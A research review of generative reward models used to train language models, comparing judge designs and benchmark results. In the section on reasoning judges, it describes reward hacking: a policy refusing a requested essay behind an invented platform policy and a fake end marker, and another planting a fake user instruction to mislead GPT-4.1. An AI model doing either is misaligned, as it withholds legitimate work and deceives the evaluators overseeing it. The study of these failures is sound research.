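Giving DeepSeek-GRM the correct answer raised its score on PPE Correctness from 59.8% to 91.6%. The model can compare an answer with a reference quite reliably, so its main difficulty on these questions is working out the right answer itself. Rubrics as Rewards also found gains from reference answers.

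The scalar model was also better at predicting the public's preferences, but much worse at picking the most harmless of several answers. On that part of RMB, it was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. For a developer who needs one judge for many kinds of prompts, DeepSeek-GRM's more even performance may matter more than a point or two in the average score.

### No policy training

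Liu and colleagues evaluate DeepSeek-GRM by its accuracy on benchmarks, not by training a policy with it, and leave its use in online reinforcement learning to future work. They also acknowledge that generative judges are far less efficient than scalar models of the same size, which hinders their large-scale use in training.

Drawing eight samples in parallel keeps the delay short but doesn't save computation. If the judge scored each of 16 rollouts separately, it would write 128 critiques per prompt. DeepSeek-GRM can score several answers in one critique, so judging all 16 together would reduce the number to eight. On RMB's larger sets of answers, judging them all together changed accuracy by at most half a point compared with judging them in pairs. Sixteen long rollouts from one policy would be a harder test, since they resemble one another more than benchmark answers usually do.

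Nor does higher benchmark accuracy guarantee a better policy. Later experiments have trained policies against judges that reason.

### A second look at the same answers

Extra computation can also go into one longer judgment. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that judges often comment briefly on many criteria and examine none of them properly. In the first turn of their method, branch-and-rethink, the judge picks a few of nine general dimensions, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each answer. In the second turn, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and names the better one. For the warfarin question, it might choose accuracy and safety, note that answer B never mentions bleeding, then check whether anything else in B makes up for that.

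The team, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, rewarding correct final choices and heavily penalizing format errors. The 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.2% across RewardBench, RMB and RM-Bench, the last of which tests whether style distracts a judge from content. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 82.6%, and DeepSeek-GRM-27B averaged 75.9% without voting.

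The second turn accounts for only a small part of that lead. When Jiao and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter judge work in a single turn, it still averaged 81.6%. The newer base model and different training data probably explain most of the rest. Conditioning the second turn on the first helped, since a generic instruction to look again lowered the larger judge's score by up to 2.8 points on a benchmark. Three or four turns did worse than two, which the team attributes to the judge inventing errors as it keeps rechecking.

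The 8-billion-parameter judge took 9.5 seconds per comparison on two H100 GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.25 seconds and averaged 78.8% accuracy. Jiao and colleagues reply that training systems can compute rewards in parallel with policy updates, so a slow judge need not delay training. The developer still has to pay for the GPUs, however, and the main experiments don't test whether a policy benefits from the judge's extra accuracy.

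### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

DeepSeek-GRM and branch-and-rethink are trained on whether the judge chose correctly. A judge can therefore be rewarded even if it picks an answer for its length, happens to be right, and then writes reasons to support the choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* and trained a judge, STEP-GRM, to avoid it.

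STEP-GRM writes criteria for comparing two answers, gives a verdict on each criterion (A, B or tie) and then makes a final choice. During training, a separate small model called the probe gives its own verdict on each criterion, using the prompt and both answers but not the judge's verdicts. The judge gets a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that match the probe's, and this reward has the same weight as the one for the final choice. Suppose the judge correctly prefers A on the warfarin question and marks it better on the bleeding warning, the referral and plain wording. If the probe agrees on the first two but finds B's wording plainer, the judge gets 2/3 for its verdicts.

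To improve the criteria themselves, the team used self-distillation, the technique from CriPO, with a good reference rubric as the teacher's extra information. They then compared the judges' evaluations with human feedback from the HelpSteer3 dataset:

| Training of the judge | Correct final choice (%) | Criteria that match human reasons (%) | Correct verdicts on matched criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
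| Fine-tuning on examples only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on the final choice | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Plus self-distillation but no probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Training on the final choice alone improved the judge's choices but made its stated reasons worse, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, organized the human feedback into criteria and scored the matches. The training examples came from a model of the same family, so some of STEP-GRM's advantage may reflect similar phrasing. Phrasing is less likely to explain the drop from 58.62 to 54.28, because both judges started from the same examples.

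Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, describe a similar failure with a different remedy. Their judge, RightDiff, first lists the differences between two answers and labels each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, applies them and picks a winner. The reward multiplies two quantities:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \cdot R_{\text{align}}$$

R_out is 1 if the judge makes the right choice and 0 if it makes the wrong one. R_align measures how much of a reference list of reasons the judge found. Another model determines this by matching the judge's claims to the list. If the list has four reasons and the judge fully matches three, it earns 0.75 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, however good its reasons look.

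The matching needed safeguards because a judge can hack its reward during training. Each claim may match only one reference reason, and claims beyond the number of reference reasons don't count. Without that limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

The RightDiff paper measured how often a judge made the right choice without the evidence in the reference list. The rate was 11.5% after fine-tuning on examples. Reinforcement learning on the final choice raised it to 21.6%, and the full RightDiff reward lowered it to 5.1%. The low figure is partly expected, since RightDiff rewards matching this kind of list. The rise to 21.6% is more informative, and accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.5% to 71.8% alongside it. The RightDiff and STEP-GRM papers share a first author and the same sources of preference data, so RightDiff doesn't independently confirm the STEP-GRM result.

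Supervising critiques has not yet produced the most accurate judges. All three of these judges start from Qwen3-8B and draw on largely the same public preference data:

| Judge | What the reward depends on | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-rethink | Final choice, format | 91.0 | 85.0 |
| STEP-GRM | Final choice, verdicts on criteria, format | 87.2 | 75.7 |
| RightDiff | Final choice, match with reference reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 |

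The RightDiff paper claims that its model surpasses all open-source reward models, but its comparison leaves out branch-and-rethink, whose model files are public. Branch-and-rethink scores about 9 points higher than RightDiff on the benchmark designed to catch judges swayed by style, even though its critiques earned no direct reward for their content. Differences in the amount of training or the length of the critiques could explain the gap.

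The case for supervising critiques therefore depends on what happens when a policy trains against the judge. A policy can learn to exploit a judge's hidden reliance on length, whereas a judge that decides for sound reasons should be harder to exploit. The two papers test this only indirectly, by using each judge to guide direct preference optimization of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the policy learns from preferences collected in advance. The average of three win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval rose from 40.3 to 48.8 with STEP-GRM and 48.7 with RightDiff, compared with 47.1 for the best earlier reward models.

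Neither comparison includes a policy trained with the judge that learned only from the final choice, so neither shows that better critiques caused the gains. The preferences were fixed in advance, so no judge scored the policies' outputs during training and the policies had no chance to exploit one.

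## Policies trained with judges that reason

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a judge's accuracy on a benchmark can mislead if the policy's answers differ much from the benchmark's. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores predict well how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several answers, but that in reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model descended from the same model. Researchers have to train policies against both judges that reason and judges that don't to find out whether reasoning makes a judge better for training.

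### A gold judge and its smaller copies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team from Meta and Yale, ran the most thorough comparison of this kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as the truth. The judge reasons at length before scoring each answer with a whole number from 0 to 9. They prompted it to put following the user's instruction first and to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor.

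The researchers collected about 164,000 training examples scored by the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. The judges without reasoning, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned by supervised fine-tuning to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, which is called distillation. They then went through GRPO with the reward

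$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's. A judgment without a valid score earned −1. This second stage mainly repaired the format, cutting malformed judgments from 5–10% to under 1%.

Each judge then scored the rollouts of three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The policies were trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that assigned 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8 returned 7.4. A reasoning judge used 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy did. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts at different points in training.

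### Judges without reasoning

Most policies trained with these judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, even on held-out prompts. The gold judge's scores peaked and then fell for all three policies and every size of training judge. Larger training judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Penalizing the Llama policy for moving away from its starting model didn't stop the decline either, at any of the four penalty strengths tested.

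Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The judges saw a solution but no reference answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 68% to 100% in 150 steps, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Wang used untrained judges and very small policies, so the results may not hold for larger ones, but they don't rely on another judge to measure accuracy.

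### What the reasoning judges taught

The gold judge's scores for policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Scores declined again only with the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, and less severely than with judges that did not reason.

A policy trained with a reasoning judge can earn a high score by misleading the judge, a problem that is visible in the answers but not in the curves, which look good on their own. In one example, a user asks for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy refuses, claiming that platform policy forbids it to write text. It then adds a line marking the end of the response, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented policy that forbids essays about habits. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b accepts the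 invented policy as real, and it gives the answer a 9.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of this policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to counter it, but this didn't work. The late rise in score doesn't reflect better answers, since the user gets no essay. The policy had learned to exploit the training judge in a way that also raised the gold judge's scores. Some of the slow improvement before the jump may have been real, but the paper reports no human ratings that could show it.

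Other judges share the weakness. On Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The team also trained a Llama policy with a pairwise reasoning judge, which took about six times as long. These are win rates in percent, adjusted for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
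| Llama policy, pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus came close to o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. The pairwise policy used a different trick. When asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video, it wrote a script, then a fake user instruction demanding two exact headings and a particular last word, then an answer that met those demands. GPT-4.1 treated the fake instruction as the user's and marked down the baseline's script for ignoring it. The winning script probably doesn't run, because it calls a screenshot function that the video library doesn't seem to have.

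The two Qwen policies scored lower on Arena-Hard, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models. A policy trained with a reasoning judge won't necessarily find an exploit that works on other judges, but a high score on this benchmark can't rule out that it has.

### Rubrics, distillation and length of reasoning

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what produced the high gold scores. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement.

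| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.82 | Scores fall |
| No reasoning, 14B, with gold judge's rubrics | 89.72 | Scores fall |
| Reasoning, 4B, distillation and GRPO | 85.94 | Scores rise to a very high level |
| Reasoning, 8B, distillation and GRPO | 89.34 | Scores rise to a very high level |
| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO only | 85.10 | Reward hacking, as without reasoning |
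| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 85.99 | Reward hacking, as without reasoning |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, worse on average than high |
| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.88 | More severe reward hacking than with medium effort |

For the rubric test, gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each prompt, and the judge used them during its training and when scoring the policy. Rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, and the trained judge's from 87.82 to 89.72. The trained judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking. The judge gave one overall score after reading the rubric, so the test doesn't cover scoring each criterion separately.

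The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differ by less than one point in agreement, but the policies trained with them had opposite outcomes. The difference was that only one judge had access to the gold judge's reasoning during training. The amount of reasoning also mattered. The high-effort judge wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium one 200 and the low one 43. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but was not trained on the gold judge's scores improved the policies only slightly.

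Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning process can be critical, which is true if the aim is a high score from the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. But the highest scores went to refusals and invented rules, so a judge that learned the gold judge's way of reasoning may also have learned its faults. A policy that exploits those faults would then get high scores from both judges. If so, the ablations mostly measure how closely a small judge copies a large one, including its faults. The judges without reasoning are no safer, since their policies hacked them too, although the gold judge detected it in those cases.

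### The opposite ranking in creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on short stories and reached the opposite ranking. For their gold judge, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on Reddit votes for stories. It picked the better of two stories without reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained the smaller judges on its choices, using either supervised fine-tuning on the verdict alone or GRPO with reasoning.

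At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges without reasoning did. The team then trained policies by online direct preference optimization, in which the policy repeatedly writes new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better one. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge without reasoning reached a higher peak Elo rating from the gold judge. The average lead was 126 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in five settings. After their peaks, policies lost an average of 60 points with the judges without reasoning and 130 with the reasoning judges.

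Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make the resulting policy worse. The gold judge gave a higher rating to a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that had 79.2% accuracy than to one trained with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%. Increasing the judge's size helped more consistently, at least for judges that did not reason, and policies kept improving even when the judge was larger than the policy. This fits Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which larger judges led to later and higher peaks.

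When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters and the judge did not reason, 94% of the peak policy's stories had the same opening line. In a small check, a different judge, Qwen3-235B, preferred stories from policies trained with judges that did not reason in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to a tie. Raychev and colleagues therefore claim only that judges without reasoning did better under their own gold judge.

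The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Neither Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges nor the GRPO-only judges that failed in the Meta and Yale experiment had gold reasoning to imitate. In both studies, the policies with the highest gold scores were mostly trained with judges that worked like the gold judge, using distilled reasoning in one study and a direct verdict in the other. Raychev and colleagues suggest that their gold judge and the similar small judges may share preferences inherited from their original models. Neither study tests this explanation, and the two also differ in task, algorithm and length of training. Human ratings of both sets of policies would help settle the question.

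### Longer reasoning and sounder reasons

An earlier experiment found little difference either way. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B judges to reason for 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and compared them with judges that wrote short explanations and voted over four samples. The judges with long reasoning were far more accurate on RM-Bench, at 75.1% against about 68% for short explanations, even with 16 votes. But when the team used the judges to train policies, win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were almost the same after adjustment for length:

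| Judge in training | Win rate, length-controlled (%) | Win rate, raw (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 31.1 | 2,296 |
| Scalar reward model | 27.5 | 33.1 | 2,300 |
| Short explanations, human-written examples | 31.9 | 40.3 | 2,430 |
| Long reasoning, choice of the better answer | 31.6 | 47.2 | 2,838 |
| Long reasoning, graded preference | 31.9 | 42.7 | 2,574 |

Hong and colleagues found that both kinds of judge were about equally accurate on prompts similar to the policy's training prompts, at 65.0% and 64.4%. The extra reasoning helped on difficult benchmark questions that were rare in training. Policies trained with long-reasoning judges had a higher raw win rate, but they also wrote longer answers.

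In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared judges that all reason and checked whether their reasons were sound. Two of the judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily during training with both, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches.

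Lai and colleagues report that the share of a judge's choices with both the right verdict and matching reasons correlates with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96, and accuracy alone at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six, the paper's tables give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. The combined measure still looks like the better predictor, but six judges are too few to establish by how much.

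The team also trained judges with and without a reward for sound reasons, the comparison missing from the work on STEP-GRM and RightDiff, and then used them to train Qwen3-8B. Here the results are averaged separately for tests that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and tests that a model judges:

| Judge in training | Five tests checked by program | Three tests scored by a model |
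|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, reward for verdict only | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, reward for verdict and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, reward for verdict only | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, reward for verdict and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

At both sizes, rewarding sound reasons gave the better policy on both groups of tests. This is the best evidence so far that the quality of a judge's reasoning matters to the policy, because a program, not a judge, checks one group of tests. But every policy ended slightly below its starting point on those tests, and all the average gains came from the tests that a model scores. These include Arena-Hard-V2, where Llama's refusals and fake instructions scored so well.

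## Judges in the training of open frontier models

Most of the policies in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The developers of the largest open-weight models use judge rewards on policies with hundreds of billions of parameters, and in some cases more than a trillion. Their technical reports show which designs they trusted enough to use in a product. They provide much less evidence that the judge helped, presumably because few companies will repeat a training run of that size to test one component.

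### Models that judge their own answers

A self-critique reward comes from the policy, or a copy of it, judging its own rollouts. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested an early form of this in January 2024, under the name self-rewarding language models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B both to answer prompts and to grade answers, then repeated a cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to each new prompt.
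2. The same model grades each answer on a scale from 0 to 5.
3. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a preference pair.
4. Direct preference optimization on these pairs produces the next version of the model, which starts the cycle again.

Two rounds of training raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.94% to 20.44%. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. But the average length of its answers more than doubled, and the win rates were not adjusted for length, so some of the gain probably comes from the longer answers.

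The design saves the developer from training and running a second large model, and the judge can improve along with the policy. However, the two may share mistakes. A model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin will leave out the warning, and then won't mark the answer down for the omission. A rubric that names the risk can catch this omission, but only if its writer knew about the risk.

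### DeepSeek-V3 and voting

DeepSeek used self-feedback in training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters released in December 2024. Following the approach of Constitutional AI, it had V3 evaluate answers to open-ended questions several times and used the result of the vote as feedback. DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, which measures the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
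|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one verdict | 96.9 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, majority of six | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 96.4 | 79.7 | 91.1 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

Voting raised the judge's average score by 2.6 points, enough to pass Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Almost half of the gain came from the reasoning questions, where the judge can work out which answer is right. The two chat categories are closer to DeepSeek's actual use of the votes, and their scores rose by 0 and 2.8 points.

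These numbers measure V3's accuracy as a judge. DeepSeek claims that the self-feedback also significantly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations, but it published no comparison with a version trained without it. V3 scored far higher than its predecessor V2.5 on Arena-Hard (85.5 against 76.2) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (70.0 against 50.5). But V3 was also a much larger model with better training data, including examples from an internal version of R1, so those gains can't be credited to the votes.

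Besides using self-feedback as a reward for V3, DeepSeek trained a reward model from a fine-tuned copy of V3. When a question had a free-form reference answer, this model checked whether the policy's answer matched it. For creative writing and similar prompts, it received only the question and the policy's answer. Its training data included the reasoning behind each reward. DeepSeek says this helps reduce reward hacking on some tasks but, again, gives no measurement. A month later, the company published R1, which it had trained on preference-based rewards for only 400 steps, and warned about reward hacking.

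### Kimi K2's critic

The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave self-critique a larger role in Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters that it released in July 2025. Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, call the method a self-critique rubric reward. They use it for prompts such as creative writing and open-ended questions, alongside verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and logic puzzles. It works as follows:

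1. During supervised fine-tuning, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
2. In reinforcement learning, K2 writes several rollouts for a general prompt.
3. K2 then acts as the critic. It compares the rollouts in pairs, with a set of rubrics in view, and ranks them.
4. The ranking supplies the rewards that update the policy.
5. Rollouts from the verifiable prompts keep updating the critic throughout.

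Moonshot doesn't use GRPO for the update. For K rollouts to a prompt x, it minimizes

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group, π_old is the policy that wrote the rollouts, π_θ is the policy being updated and τ controls how far one update can go. The term for a rollout is zero when its new probability is e^((r_i − r̄)/τ) times the old one. If τ were 0.5, for example, a rollout with a reward 0.25 above average would become about 1.65 times as likely, and one with a reward 0.25 below average about 0.61 times as likely.

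As in GRPO, a response's reward matters only relative to the group average. But Moonshot doesn't divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, so small differences in reward cause only small updates.

But this protection may not apply to the self-critique reward. Bai and colleagues don't explain how a ranking becomes the number r_i. If the reward depends only on rank, eight nearly identical answers will receive the same spread of rewards as eight very different ones, and noise in the comparisons will again have its full effect.

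Ranking within a group also makes it harder for the developer to track progress. If rewards depend only on rank, their average is the same at every step, whereas a Likert judge's average score rises or falls during training, though the trend can mislead. Moonshot would need a separate test to find out whether K2's stories were getting better or K2 had started to exploit its critic.

### Teaching the critic with mathematics

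In the fifth step, the most distinctive part of the design, K2's critic learns from prompts like the divisor question, where a program checks which rollouts are right. Bai and colleagues don't specify the training loss. Presumably, the critic judges the rollouts and the update favours judgments that agree with the program's results.

Moonshot expects two benefits, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the critic keeps up with the policy because it is continually trained on recent rollouts. But those rollouts come from mathematics, code and similar verifiable prompts. If K2 develops a new way to get high scores from the critic on short stories, it may never appear in rollouts on the verifiable prompts.

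The second expected benefit is that practice in judging verifiable tasks improves the critic's judgment on subjective ones. That could happen if both depend on reading carefully and noticing errors. A critic that has learned to check a derivation may also check the facts and inferences in a medical answer more carefully. The reason it would learn which of two story endings is more moving is less clear. DeepSeek-GRM judged chat answers fairly accurately but did no better than chance on code, so a judge's skill can differ greatly between tasks.

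Bai and colleagues assert the transfer but report no accuracy for the critic before or after these updates. A simple test would have been to freeze one copy of the critic after fine-tuning, keep updating another, and compare each copy's choices between K2's later stories with human choices.

### Kimi's rubrics and their side effects

The critic works with three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics express general values, prescriptive rubrics forbid particular habits, and Moonshot's data team writes further rubrics for specific kinds of instruction. An appendix prints the first two sets:

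| Rubric | Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Core | Answer the user's question fully but briefly, avoid long lists, and give a single clear answer when the user expects a choice |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | Core | Keep a natural conversation going, add relevant observations and adapt the tone |
| Objective and grounded interaction | Core | Stay on the subject, without flattery or remarks about the question itself |
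| Initial praise | Prescriptive | Don't begin by complimenting the user or the question |
| Explicit justification | Prescriptive | Don't explain why the answer is good or how it fulfils the request |

None of these criteria contains facts about a particular prompt. For the warfarin question, they cover whether the answer is clear, brief and suitably warm, but the information about bleeding risk has to come from K2 itself. In Rubrics as Rewards, by contrast, the criteria supply the facts. Moonshot can rely on general criteria because its critic is as large as its policy, but the facts available to the critic then limit what the reward can correct. The data team's rubrics may be more specific, but the report gives no examples of them.

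Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2, as the critic, can weigh the rest against its own preferences. The appendix therefore shows what the critic is supposed to consider, but not how much each rubric counts.

The prescriptive rubrics are meant to eliminate reward hacking. Self-praise of the kind Rezaei and colleagues describe, such as "This answer covers every risk your father faces", does not help the family but may persuade a judge. Moonshot presumably added the two rules after seeing these habits in its own runs, though the report gives no figures on how common the habits were or whether the rules stopped them.

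Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective, and that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. They attribute this to the core rubrics, which reward a single, decisive recommendation, and to the prescriptive rules, which discourage disclaimers and phrases like "I might be wrong".

This matters in medicine, where a disclaimer can be one of the most useful sentences in an answer. A good answer about the father's painkiller might add, "I don't know what else he takes, so show the pharmacist his full list of medicines." A critic that treats hedging as filler would rank that answer below one that confidently recommends another painkiller.

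The second reason also doesn't quite match the appendix, where the two prescriptive rules forbid compliments and self-justification but don't mention hedging. Either Moonshot used rules that it didn't print, or the critic applied the rule about self-justification too broadly. Moonshot could reword an unprinted rule, but it would be harder to correct a critic that penalizes something its rubric doesn't forbid.

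### What K2's results can show

K2's training uses other judge rewards besides self-critique. For complex instructions, a program checks requirements such as length and a judge model checks the less mechanical ones, with an extra check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Another judge checks for sentences that make factual claims the supplied context doesn't support, and its verdicts also serve as a reward. Each task type also has a token budget, and answers that exceed it lose reward, which limits how far the policy can raise its judge scores by writing longer answers.

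On Arena-Hard v2, the finished K2 did best relative to other models on creative writing, the kind of open-ended prompt for which Moonshot had used the self-critique reward. Its win rate on those prompts was 85.0%, compared with 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 54.5%, behind Claude Opus 4 at 59.7%.

This is consistent with self-critique having worked. However, a model judge scores this benchmark, and the Llama policies in the Meta and Yale experiment also did very well on it by deceiving the judge. Nothing suggests that K2 did the same.

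Human votes are better evidence that K2 improved, because a policy that had learned only to exploit its own critic's errors would be unlikely to do so well with people. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, and first among open models, after more than 3,000 blind votes. But voters compare finished models, so K2's rank also reflects its pretraining, fine-tuning data and verifiable rewards. Bai and colleagues attribute broad improvements, including in creative writing, to the self-critique framework, but they report no comparison with a version of K2 trained without it.

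### From chat answers to agents

Moonshot extended the method in its next major report, *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026). The model also handles images and video and works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Moonshot still uses rule-based rewards where a program can check the result. For general tasks, it uses generative reward models that judge by Moonshot's own list of values, including helpfulness, the right level of detail and close adherence to instructions.

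The main change is that these judges now also score coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished work such as documents or web pages. In these settings, Moonshot uses the judge in addition to the verified reward. If eight rollouts each write a program that passes the tests, the verified reward is the same for all of them, but a judge can still rank the one with a clean interface and a short explanation higher.

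Combining the judge's score with a verified reward also limits the harm a bad judge can do, provided the weights are sensible. If passing the tests earns 1 point and the judge adds at most 0.3, a failing program can't outscore a passing one. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't give the weights it uses for the two rewards. On prompts without a verified reward, the judge's influence has no such limit.

To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot also used several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task instead of relying on a single preference signal. A policy that learns to satisfy one rubric will lose some of that advantage when another applies. But if the same judge applies every rubric and tends to favour confident answers, changing the criteria may not remove that tendency. The report does not compare using one rubric with using several.

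It is also unclear whether K2.5 still judges its own outputs. The report describes the new judges as a continuation of K2's self-critique but doesn't identify the model they use. A separate judge, the older K2, checks the answers to one type of visual puzzle.

The only clear case of reward hacking in Moonshot's description of K2.5's training involves a reward that a program calculates. K2.5 can divide a task among subagents that work in parallel, and Moonshot encouraged this by rewarding the model for creating them. The model could earn this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work usefully, so Moonshot added a second reward for completed subtasks. It reduced both rewards to zero over the course of training. Subagents are easy to count, so Moonshot could describe the problem precisely. A gradual drift towards answers that only sound more helpful would be much harder to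 notice.

### DeepSeek-V4 judges its own work

DeepSeek was cautious about learned rewards when training R1, but later relied on judges for everything that programs can't check. By DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), a generative reward model scored responses to general prompts, using a separate rubric for each prompt. For DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, the company dropped scalar reward models altogether.

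V4's training data for these tasks include rubrics, and the policy itself serves as the generative reward model. DeepSeek also applies reinforcement learning to the judging, so the same network learns to write and evaluate answers at the same time and can use its reasoning ability for both. DeepSeek says this approach needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks.

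DeepSeek doesn't say what counts as a good judgment in this training. It may have used the human annotations as the standard, much as it used known preferences to train DeepSeek-GRM. The annotations would then correct the judge when its verdicts moved away from human ones. If the standard was instead V4's own verdicts, training could make the judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

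Both Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 judge their own rollouts, but they differ in several ways:

| | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|
| How the model first learns to judge | Preference data in supervised fine-tuning | Not specified |
| What updates the judge later | Results of verifiable tasks | Reinforcement learning on judging, with few human annotations |
| Criteria | General values, forbidden habits and rubrics for specific instructions | Rubrics that accompany the training data |
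| Comparison | In pairs, giving a ranking | Not specified |
| Evidence on the judge's accuracy | None | None |

DeepSeek calls V4's scoring "highly robust", but its description of the method doesn't report the judge's accuracy, how often the judge agrees with people, or how it compares with the scalar reward models that DeepSeek dropped for V4. The evaluations that follow test only finished models.

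Some of those evaluations involve the kind of work that judges reward. In a blind test, human annotators compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, such as drafting a marketing proposal. V4 won or tied 63% of the comparisons. It did particularly well on task completion and content quality, but it sometimes overlooked formatting requirements and was weaker at condensing long material. In Chinese creative writing, it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on quality 77.5% of the time. On the most demanding writing prompts, it lost to the older Claude Opus 4.5, 45.9% to 52.0%.

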